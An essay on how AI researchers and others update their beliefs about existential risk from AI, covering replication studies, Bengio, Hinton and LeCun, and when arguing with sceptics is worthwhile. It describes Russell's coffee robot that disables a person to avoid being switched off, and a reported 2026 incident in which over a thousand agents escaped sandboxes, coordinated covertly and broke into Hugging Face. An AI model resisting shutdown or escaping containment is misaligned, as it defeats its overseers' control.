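AI researchers are experts, so they have more knowledge they can use to defend a mistake. Psychology offers a good test of whether experts do this, because over the past fifteen years teams of laboratories have repeated many well-known experiments with large samples, and some of the original effects disappeared.

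*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports a survey of 1,096 psychologists before and after other teams repeated a set of studies. Beforehand, each psychologist read summaries of the studies, estimated the size of each effect, and gave the probability that it was more than trivial (d above 0.1). Some also predicted how they would respond to the results. Once the replications were complete, the psychologists gave their estimates again.

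Psychologists who saw the results of replication studies moved their beliefs towards those results, by about as much as they had predicted they would. McDiarmid found no sign that they judged replications more harshly when the findings threatened what they already believed, or that a personal stake in an effect or a lack of expertise kept them from updating. People who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more. The psychologists did better than one would expect from Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

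The psychologists still moved less than Bayes' rule requires of someone who trusts the replications. Someone who trusts them less should move less. Suppose a psychologist gives an effect a 50% chance of being real, and a sound replication would fail 5% of the time if it is real and 95% of the time if it isn't. After a failure, her credence should drop to 5%. But suppose she also thinks there is a 20% chance that the replication was flawed, in which case it would fail half the time whether or not the effect is real. The probability of a failure is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14% if the effect is real and 86% if it isn't, so her credence should drop only to 14%. That is nearly three times as high as it would be if she fully trusted the replication, and an observer who assumed she did would call her stubborn.

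Researchers' judgements depend on how a result came about. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, gave psychologists imaginary sets of four experiments testing one theory. Belief in the theory rose with the number of significant results. An exact repeat of an experiment changed belief more than a test of the same idea by another method, and belief was lower among those who suspected that the experimenters had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Readers have the same reason for suspicion when a laboratory reports dangerous behaviour by an AI system in a scenario it chose. By analogy, an exact reproduction by an independent team might persuade more sceptics than another laboratory's demonstration in a new scenario.

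People who analyse the data themselves don't always change their minds. In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, research teams stated how plausible they found a link between religiosity and well-being before and after analysing the same dataset. Afterwards, 45% of the teams found the link more plausible, 10% found it less plausible, and 45% hadn't changed their view. Most teams had already expected the link, so few had to reverse their view.

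### Policymakers and uncertain results

Officials who decide on AI policy need to judge how strong evidence is, and there is some reason to doubt that they do this well. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied this with participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw the results of an evaluation, and estimated again. They revised their estimates more when the programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

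The correct adjustment is easy to state if both the old estimate and the study's error follow a normal distribution:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (study result − old estimate), where w = s₀² ÷ (s₀² + s₁²).

Here s₀ is the person's uncertainty about the old estimate and s₁ is the study's uncertainty. For example, an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 5 points, give or take 2, and then reads a study that found 10. If the study's uncertainty is 1 point, w is 0.8 and she should move to 9. If it is 4 points, w is 0.2 and she should move only to 6. An official who neglects precision moves her estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

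That habit would lead officials to give too much weight to a weak study of AI risk and too little to a strong one. The preference for good news probably works against anyone warning of a disaster. It's unclear how far either bias carries over to AI risk, because the people at the development workshops were estimating the benefits of programmes they mostly wanted to succeed.

### Planck's principle

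The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, arguing with eminent people who dismiss existential risk from AI is largely a waste of time.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading figure survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. People who had never collaborated with the scientist published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to produce highly cited papers.

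So a dominant figure can hold back new directions in a field. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and didn't measure anyone's beliefs. Outsiders may have stayed away because they saw the field as the star's territory, even if the star never rejected a good argument. Evidence on individuals supports Planck's claim less. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. They reported in *Planck's Principle* (1978) that age explained less than a tenth of the variation.

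Waiting for new researchers to replace old ones is a slow way to change a field's opinion. If the forecasts in AI Impacts' latest survey are right, machines could outperform people at every task while many of today's leading figures in AI are still working. AI also has no single dominant researcher whose departure would make room for other views, because its most eminent researchers disagree about the risk.

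### From hoaxes and replications to forecasts

Conspiracy theories about the past tend to conflict with existing records. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a rod along the top edge held it out. Psychologists who doubt a replication can look at its results. A person arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2100 has no comparable evidence for the central claim. They can cite results about present systems, but the argument from those results to extinction involves several disputed steps.

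The closest experimental match is research on conspiracy theories about events so recent that the facts were still unclear. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with a total of 1,514 believers. The researchers ran one in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with a chatbot lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. That is roughly half the effect for established theories in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, although the models and procedures differed. A fact sheet with 15 sourced items, which was not tailored to each person's own reasons, had only about a fifth to a seventh of the conversation's effect.

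When the chatbot had few facts to offer, it instead asked people to question their evidence and warned them against jumping to conclusions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an early report on the Trump experiment, attributes the effect partly to this caution. In the case of AI, pointing out how little anyone knows about future systems should unsettle both people who are certain that nothing can go wrong and people who are certain that everyone will die. This approach can move someone from near-certainty to "I don't know", but it can't by itself give them a reason to put the risk at 20% rather than 2%.

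Election campaigns are another comparison, since voters can't look up who would govern better. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. Again, chatbots instructed not to use facts did much worse. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States, whereas the change in conspiracy beliefs had lasted two months. Changing people's views on contested questions may be easier than making the change last.

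The same studies give dismissers a fair reason to be wary of persuasive arguments. Claims that sounded like evidence persuaded voters whether or not they were true, and chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. If fluent, detailed argument works almost as well for falsehoods, its effect on an audience is weak evidence of who is right. A chatbot could presumably talk worried people out of believing in existential risk in the same way.

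The same effect would also look much smaller in someone who starts near zero. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief in the standard condition fell from 80.5 to 65.9, though responses varied widely, and 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. If we treat the averages as probabilities, the odds roughly halved, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about two. Evidence of the same strength would move an engineer who gives existential risk a credence of 0.1% to only about 0.2%, even though she would have responded to the argument as much as the average conspiracy believer did.

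Unlike these participants, experts can also answer back. The chatbot could draw on more relevant evidence than almost any believer, and Costello and colleagues think this was its main advantage. When an activist argues with a senior machine-learning researcher, the researcher usually has that advantage. Encouragingly, conspiracy believers who had heard counterarguments before were no harder to persuade. But those who had judged the earlier counterarguments weak changed their views less, and many dismissive researchers would also call the arguments for AI risk weak.

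The adversarial collaboration is the closest thing to a direct test of how well-informed sceptics respond, and it fits this pessimistic reading. Its sceptics barely changed their views, although their opponents addressed their particular objections at length. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study changed their views much more readily, but they had new data. The contrast suggests that expertise doesn't stop people from responding to evidence, and that the sceptics had encountered many arguments but few results that both sides would interpret the same way.

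The conspiracy experiments apply best to the claims in a dismisser's case that can already be checked. Some people dismiss existential risk because they think no serious scientist believes in it, or that no AI system has ever acted against its instructions outside science fiction. Surveys and incident reports contradict both claims, and a short, specific correction might well change their minds about them. That would remove a bad reason for dismissing the risk, but whether they then raise their estimate of it depends on their other reasons, and an expert may have several good ones.

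## AI researchers who changed their minds, and those who did not

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. All three had heard arguments about its dangers. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton announced that they had become seriously worried about losing control of AI, while LeCun remained unworried. Their statements, some made years before anyone asked them to explain a change of mind, give a rough idea of how much argument influenced their views.

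### The 2019 exchange about a coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell replied online with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell said that the robot would press the button, even without a survival instinct or desire for power, because this makes it more likely to deliver the coffee.

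Suppose the coffee is worth one point, and the person has a probability p of switching the robot off before it fetches the coffee. The robot can expect 1 − p points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it will press the button however small p is.

LeCun and Zador objected to the set-up. Zador said that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability r, pressing the button is worth 1 − r, and the robot will press only if r is smaller than p. LeCun said that designers would build in safeguards, and he compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. If the robot loses c points for harming a person, it will press only if c is smaller than p, so a modest penalty is enough to stop it.

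The remaining question was whether designers would think of every penalty they needed. Another participant, Richard Mallah, thought there were too many to list and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right. LeCun answered that people could correct a bad objective once problems appeared, as Facebook had when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell said the same example showed that a competent company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun eventually suggested that they agreed nobody can foresee every effect of an objective. He wrote that perhaps they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a system that was dangerously powerful and somehow impossible to correct.

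Bengio mostly mediated, but he also worried that someone might release a dangerous system out of greed, and that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. When LeCun proposed using AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems, Bengio replied that the learned critics he knew from machine learning tend to be biased, so a lot more research was needed. He thought it was unclear whether people could solve the problem, but reasonable to expect that they would.

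Nobody visibly changed sides, but Bengio understood Russell's argument and accepted much of it more than three years before he acted on it.

### What Bengio says changed his mind

Bengio had also read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* that year. He says in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood its arguments intellectually but hadn't absorbed what they meant for him or his career. He expected human-level AI in decades to centuries, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also thought it would be hard to design safety measures for machines nobody yet knew how to build. He was glad that some people studied the problem, and he carried on with his own work.

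When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had been working for over two years on a method that he thought might supply what such systems still lacked, so he concluded with 90% confidence that human-level AI was five to 20 years away.

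Bengio thought he might know how to build the missing part. A researcher who believed it would take decades had less reason to revise a forecast after seeing the same chatbot produce fluent text.

After ChatGPT alarmed him, Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent reliably controllable. He also credits a talk by Hinton on the advantages of digital minds. He had encountered an argument before ChatGPT alarmed him, but he was much readier to act on the arguments he encountered afterwards.

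He writes at length about how psychologically hard it was to accept the conclusion, which meant questioning the value of his life's work. He thinks most people would rather brush such thoughts aside or find a comforting reply. He mentions that he could not stop thinking about a grandchild, then 20 months old. He told Time that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

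Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, but it doesn't show that researchers who resist the conclusion are wrong. Bengio says he is probably still biased himself, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he adds that he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry.

His memory of his earlier views is also a little hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. In the 2023 essay he says it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands. Yet in 2019 he had asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI. They don't strictly contradict each other, but the change looks larger in the essay than in his earlier writing. Time calls his first reaction to ChatGPT "visceral", but in his own essay he says he began by looking for mistakes and became worried gradually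 over the winter and spring.

### What Hinton says changed his mind

Hinton seems to have seen danger in AI by 2015, although he is often described as suddenly discovering it in 2023. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records a conversation at a Royal Society meeting in which he told Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

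The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He granted that biology lets babies control their mothers, but said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He became famous for a similar argument eight years later.

Hinton changed his view of how good the machines were. He gave his reasons in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview recorded just after he left Google. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. Another was that chatbots knew thousands of times more than any person, though they had only about a trillion connections and a brain has roughly 100 trillion. He took this to mean that they had a better way of storing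 what they learned.

The last reason, which had occurred to him only a couple of months earlier, was that thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that they exchange trillions of bits a second, while people exchange hundreds through speech. For about 50 years he had assumed that making computers more like brains would make them better, but he now thought that they might already have a better way of learning than brains do.

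These reasons can be disputed. A chatbot is trained on far more text than anyone could read, so its wide knowledge may be weak evidence of how efficiently it learns. Knowing many facts is also different from being able to plan a takeover. Later that year, Gary Marcus wrote in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake.

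Hinton described a narrow change of mind, with Fortune (2023) quoting him as saying that he had suddenly switched his views on "whether these things are going to be more intelligent than us". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once thought this could take up to 50 years and now tentatively expected it in five to 20. He told The Spectator that by then he had been unable to sleep for months (*Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*).

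Although Hinton had changed his forecast and his job, he didn't sign the letter calling for a pause, because he thought nobody could stop such useful technology. Bengio, by contrast, wanted the pause. Hinton wanted companies to spend about as much on keeping AI under control as on developing it, instead of the roughly 1% he thought they were spending. He didn't claim to know how things would turn out, and said it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic.

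### How an argument can prepare a change

Bengio and Hinton both accepted part of the case for existential risk years before it worried them much. This suggests that an argument can prepare someone to change their mind after a later event. For example, suppose a researcher estimates the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years by multiplying the chance that superhuman AI arrives in that time by the chance of catastrophe if it does. The figures below are invented, apart from the 90%, which roughly matches Bengio's forecast.

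| What the researcher has met | Superhuman AI within 20 years | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Russell's argument only | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| ChatGPT only | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Both | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The argument this researcher read in Russell made his estimate ten times what it would otherwise have been, both before and after ChatGPT appeared. Before ChatGPT, the increase would be less than one percentage point, and someone who surveyed him might conclude that the argument had failed. When ChatGPT appeared, his estimate would jump to 18%, and he might give the chatbot all the credit, but without the argument his estimate would have reached only 1.8%.

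In this calculation, an argument heard after ChatGPT would have had the same effect as one heard before. Arguing early has an advantage only if some factor outside the calculation matters, for instance if people think more calmly about a danger that still seems remote, or need time to get used to it. The calculation also can't show that this is what happened to Bengio. To know that, someone would need to know how he would have reacted to ChatGPT if he had never read Russell or argued about the coffee robot.

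The median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys didn't move between 2022 and 2023, even though researchers, like Bengio and Hinton, came to expect powerful AI much sooner. This is partly because the survey asked about the long run, and expecting a disaster 30 years earlier doesn't make it more likely to happen eventually. Bengio had thought the danger was far off, so much of his change may have been in how urgent the problem seemed, which the survey question would not measure.

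A follow-up with Gates's interviewees could still test whether hearing the arguments makes people respond more strongly to later events. Gates spoke to them before ChatGPT came out and recorded which ones had already heard of AI alignment. If the arguments have this effect, those who knew them, or accepted them in the interview, should have become more worried in 2023 than the others did. Nobody seems to have checked, and even a clear difference might only mean that people who were already inclined to worry had read more.

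### The culture of the field

Before deep learning took off in 2012, the AI researcher David Krueger had heard that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown. He didn't worry much, because he doubted that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and assumed that the experts had good reasons to be calm. After ten years in the field, he thinks the main reasons some researchers dismiss the risk are cultural and historical, as he writes in the *New Scientist* essay *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023; also published online as *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*).

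By Krueger's account, several waves of excitement had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When outsiders began to warn about AI, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in his experience many researchers didn't know the arguments. He adds that no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone, which makes the worry easy to dismiss in a field that relies on experiments.

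If Krueger is right, the field's past indifference is weaker evidence against the risk than it looks, because it came partly from habit. But habit doesn't explain every doubter. LeCun knew the argument about instrumental convergence in 2019, since he gave five replies to it.

Expertise can also make a person slow to notice progress. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision at MIT, said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, probably at least 20 years. About a month later Google announced a system that could write captions for photographs. Poggio told The New Yorker that the system was only making automatic associations and didn't understand what it saw. He conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?" Someone who can't answer that question can go on discounting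 new results for a long time.

### LeCun and Ng

LeCun's case is stronger than his insults suggest. He grants that designing objectives is hard and that there will be mistakes, as there were with early jetliners that lost their wings, but he argues that people find and fix such mistakes. People already shape the behaviour of children through education and of companies through laws, he says, and machines should be easier because engineers can change their objectives directly. He also cites the orangutan as a clever animal without a drive to dominate.

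LeCun's career gives him a reason to trust trial and error. He says that researchers who demanded better theory abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, and his experiments helped prove those researchers wrong. The argument that AI needs a theory of safety before anyone builds it must sound to him like the same mistake. But people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. LeCun thinks they will, and his success with neural networks is only indirect evidence about that.

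Krueger gives the best short answer to LeCun's question of who would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He suggests that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. Nobody in this example is stupid or misinformed about the odds. If 100 developers each took this gamble independently, the chance that at least one system escaped would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. LeCun could reply that he disputes the 1%, and that the first near miss would make the other developers more careful.

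LeCun's disagreement with Bengio is only partly about when superhuman AI will arrive, as the Munk debate showed. Someone in LeCun's position thinks catastrophe is very unlikely even if it does arrive. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 0.01%, raising the chance of superhuman AI from 5% to 90% raises the overall risk from 0.0005% to 0.009%. Impressive new models alone won't persuade him, since he could accept every forecast of their progress and still not worry.

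Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, relies more on history. In 2023 he endorsed the argument that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. When deep learning took off, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking warned that AI might end humanity, and Ng thought the latest fears were similar. He acknowledged that the new wave was more intense and had the support of prominent scientists. He does worry that AI will cause job losses.

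A record of false alarms deserves some weight, but it can't take the probability close to zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance that the next alarm will come true at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n false ones. Fifty false alarms would give about 2%, which is low but well above LeCun's apparent estimate. The rule also treats all the alarms as equally credible, but some leading AI researchers fear AI, while few of the people who feared lifts were leading lift engineers.

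The list of false alarms is also selective, because it leaves out the warnings that proved right. Russell's example in 2019 was climate change, which nobody designed as a threat to humanity. An alarm about human extinction could never appear on a list of alarms that came true, because nobody would be left to write it. Ng's argument is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't answer any particular step of Russell's argument.

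### Whose stories get told

The three Turing Award winners are a poor sample of AI researchers, though people who campaign about AI often treat the fact that two of them became worried as evidence that informed researchers eventually do. Reporters wanted to hear from Hinton because he was famous and had left Google, while someone who had worried about AI in 2014 and gradually stopped would have had trouble getting press coverage. Scott Alexander lowered his estimate after reading about the forecasting tournament, and many less prominent people may have lowered theirs too. The unchanged median in the 2023 survey suggests either that few researchers became as worried as Bengio or that others moved in the opposite direction.

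The two reversals do show that eminent, older researchers can change their minds, contrary to the gloomiest reading of Planck's principle. Bengio had been in research since 1986, and Hinton had worked on neural networks for about half a century. They were also secure enough to say what they thought, while a young researcher who reached the same conclusion might have kept quiet.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

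In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), outside investigators found that over several months, more than 1,000 agents had exploited at least one unknown software flaw to escape environments meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. They then found a way to communicate, took on different roles and passed information to later agents. Some gave up their remaining computing resources to gather information for others. The attack was larger than OpenAI had first reported, and independent researchers say the company knew of other incidents and kept them quiet.

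People in the AI industry made several public appeals about the pace of development that year, including the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Dario Amodei. These appeals show that people were willing to speak up, but they are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Amodei was already known for his warnings, and a signature on a letter doesn't show what the signer believed in June.

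The same is true of the strongest reactions to the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when she compared it with incidents six months earlier. She had been writing about the difficulty of alignment for years. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* made the milder claim that what happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside them. Someone could accept that without believing in existential risk.

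Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that his concern came from seeing firsthand how fast the systems were improving while nobody knew how to control them safely. He is the clearest case of someone whose actions changed, though it isn't known whether he ever dismissed the risk. He thought the attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist and others also said that the race needed to slow down or stop. An event can make it politically easier for companies and governments to act, even if it changes few people's estimates of the risk.

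LeCun did not change his mind. Forlini interviewed him about the incidents for *Fortune*, which published the article on 1 October. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed leaky sandboxes. He also called effective altruism "super toxic". According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he argues that the agents did what people had designed them to do, in environments that people had failed to isolate properly, and that better security would have prevented the attack. He thinks talk of extinction frightens the public, and he is more concerned that large companies will shape regulation to keep out new competitors. He now has a new company, AMI Labs, so he has an interest in that question, as Amodei does on the other side.

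LeCun's explanation is consistent with what he said in 2019, when he predicted mistakes and corrections. The attack falls short of the danger he described then, since nobody has reported that OpenAI permanently lost the ability to shut its agents down or retrain them. But it bears on his belief that people will notice problems and fix them in time. A leading AI company ran agents without adequate safeguards and, if the independent researchers are right, didn't disclose everything it knew. Blaming humans doesn't make this reassuring, because LeCun's optimism depends on humans being competent.

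In 2023 Marcus praised Hinton's bravery in speaking out, and in 2026 he dismissed predictions of extinction within five years as fantasy. He may not have changed his mind, since he had long criticised exaggerated claims about what AI systems can do, and a person can think the stakes are high while rejecting a particular date.

No prominent dismisser appears to have publicly changed sides by early October 2026, less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is too soon to conclude that the attack had no effect on them. According to Time, Bengio too began by looking for reasons not to be impressed by ChatGPT, and he needed a whole winter and much of the spring to adjust to it. If other researchers are quietly going through something similar, their public statements won't show it yet, and by the time they do, those researchers may not clearly remember what they thought before.

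## When it is worth engaging, and how

Yann LeCun has argued with well-informed opponents since at least 2019 without visibly changing his mind about existential risk, so another hour of arguing with him in private would probably achieve little. It might be more useful to spend that hour talking to a doctoral student who has never heard the argument, or debating LeCun in front of a thousand listeners. Whether to argue with someone who dismisses the risk depends on what success would achieve and what else the speaker could do with the time.

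### What a conversation has to achieve

A conversation is worth having if

pV + O − R > C.

Here p is the chance that engaging changes the person, V is the value of that change, and O is the expected value of the effect on onlookers. R is the expected harm from hardening the person's views or sending them in a bad direction, and C is the value of the best other use of the time. The hours don't need to be subtracted separately because C already accounts for them.

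V can be small even when the person's credence changes a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* quotes a sceptic from the 2023 collaboration who thought policy should be the same whether there was a 1% or a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. Moving that person from 1% to 25% would take a great deal of evidence and might not change what they support. V also depends on whether the speaker is right. If the danger doesn't exist, a researcher who gives up work on medical imaging because of it has wasted part of her career.

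Arguing with people probably carries little risk of hardening their views, since experimenters have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. Argument may more often misdirect people. Some of the students Marius Hobbhahn spoke to wanted to redescribe their existing work as AI safety, which could use up money meant for actual safety research.

### A worked case

The best available estimate of p comes from Vael Gates's interviews. Of the 82 researchers who answered the follow-up, 12 (15%) said that the interview had led them to do something new at work. If none of the other 15 interviewees did, the rate is 12 in 97, or about 12%. Some of the 12 would have done it anyway, and others may have exaggerated out of politeness. Nobody knows how many, but if it was half of them, the rate falls to six in 97, or about 6%.

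If the interviews averaged 50 minutes, all 97 took about 81 hours. Suppose each took Gates three hours, including finding people, arranging calls and preparing. That makes 291 hours, or nearly 50 for each person who acted. Arkose later spent $1,000 a call. If the same share of people acted, that would be about $16,000 for each person who did.

In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic spent 80 hours, about as long as all of Gates's interviews combined, and the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the sceptics were spending their own time. A fairer comparison is with the median worried participant, who spent 31 hours. In that time Gates could have interviewed about ten researchers, with a roughly even chance that at least one would act.

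The two projects measured different outcomes. The collaboration also searched for cruxes, so much of its value was in showing onlookers why the two sides disagree. But for someone who only wants to change what individuals do, many short conversations look better than a few long ones.

A listener's influence can reverse that ranking. Suppose one researcher taking a new action is worth one unit, and a speaker has 30 hours to spend. The 6% comes from the estimate above, and the other probabilities are invented.

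| How the speaker spends 30 hours | Chance of success with each person | Value of a success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary researchers, three hours each | 6% | 1 | 0.6 |
| One dismissive researcher with no special influence | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| One dismissive head of a laboratory, who would move 100 people to safety work | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| The same head of a laboratory, if harder to persuade | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

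The head of the laboratory is the best choice if the chance of success is 1% and a poor one if it is 0.1%, and no study is nearly precise enough to distinguish the two. A speaker who relies on the third row should therefore have a specific reason to expect success, such as a record of the person changing their mind on a comparable question. Otherwise the speaker could justify any meeting by imagining a sufficiently powerful listener, which is a version of Pascal's mugging.

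The value of 100 also applies only if disbelief is what stops the person from acting. If Stuart Russell is right that most leading chief executives privately accept the risk and feel unable to stop, arguing further with them about the risk would achieve little. They might respond better to a workable agreement with their competitors.

### Newcomers and junior researchers

Students and recent graduates are an attractive audience because few have publicly committed to a view. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, in data from AI Impacts, researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. So did those who had thought a lot about human-level AI, though their sympathy may have led them to think about it. The age difference isn't well established either, since age made little difference to whether Gates's interviewees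 accepted the arguments.

Newcomers also tend to have mistaken beliefs that are quick to correct. Many of Gates's interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society already had the problem under control. Someone who assumes this can learn in a minute how few people work on safety compared with the number building the systems, and can check it afterwards.

But junior people decide very little, and they may take too long to become senior. A student who starts a doctorate now might be running a research group in 15 years, but if machines outperform people at every task in five, she will barely have finished her thesis. In that case it makes more sense to talk to people who already run research groups, even if most of them aren't persuaded.

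In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn argues that it is worth speaking to academics who will never change their research, because they teach the next generation, review papers and influence funding. A professor who has heard a sensible explanation may tell a student that the subject is respectable, which a follow-up survey would not record. Hobbhahn also found that academics tend to ignore blog posts but take papers seriously, even those that haven't been peer-reviewed.

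### Looking for a crux, and when to stop

Double crux is a method for wasting less time in long conversations. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, developed it for pairs of people who disagree. Each person looks for a question whose answer would change their own mind, instead of looking for weaknesses in the other's case. They compare their questions until they find one whose answer would change either person's mind, and then discuss only that. If they still disagree, they repeat the procedure on the new question.

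*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) gives language models instructions for finding cruxes, and two people could follow the same instructions. The two people would break the main question into four to eight smaller ones and ask whether reasonable forecasters would disagree about each. They would write the disputed ones as neutral factual questions with two contradictory answers, then concentrate on those where disagreement would shift the final probability most.

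Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and her colleague thinks the chance is 20%. After talking for an hour, they find that they both care about whether companies will be able to detect hidden aims in advanced AI systems.

| | Engineer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that companies can't detect hidden aims | 4% | 90% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they can't | 2% | 22% |
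| Risk of catastrophe if they can | 0.02% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 20% |

At the start their odds differ by a factor of 250. If they learned that companies could detect hidden aims, he would fall to 2% and the factor would drop to about 100. If they learned that companies couldn't, she would rise to 2% and the factor would drop to about 14, though the gap in percentage points would stay at 20. So this is a good question for both of them. They have also learned that most of their dispute is about detection, so they can now read the same papers on it.

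Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked hard for questions like this and found few that anyone could answer by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the two groups were often uncertain about different things, so investigating one group's uncertainties would often not persuade the other. People also name cruxes that turn out not to be cruxes. A researcher may say he would worry if AI systems deceived their users, then see that they do and say he would worry only if they did it without any prompting. He is less likely to shift his standard without noticing if someone asks him beforehand how much the evidence would change his mind and writes down his answer.

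The method provides a stopping rule. If somebody knows the arguments well and still can't name anything that would change their mind, p is close to zero and the speaker should talk about something else. The same applies when a listener only sympathizes with the speaker's fears, because he is responding to the speaker's state of mind rather than to a claim about AI. But a newcomer may have no crux because she has never thought about the question, and it would be a mistake to end the conversation before explaining it to her.

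### Leaving old disputes alone

Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard book talk, once hoped to resolve the main disagreements among people who work on AI alignment. By his very rough estimate, he spent about 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano and about 100 more with four people at Open Philanthropy. He tried ordinary argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, but none of it seemed to resolve long-standing disagreements any faster. He concluded that researchers should publish what they believe and get on with their work. People told him that he had convinced them of something, but their views had rarely been far from his, and he couldn't recall ever doing it on purpose.

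Everyone on Soares's list already took existential risk seriously. A dismisser shares fewer assumptions, so agreement might be even harder to reach. But Soares and Christiano had presumably already settled their easy disagreements, whereas a dismisser may hold a simple misconception that nobody has pointed out. Soares's experience is therefore a good reason to give up on someone like LeCun, who has heard the replies, but a weak reason to avoid a machine-learning professor who hasn't.

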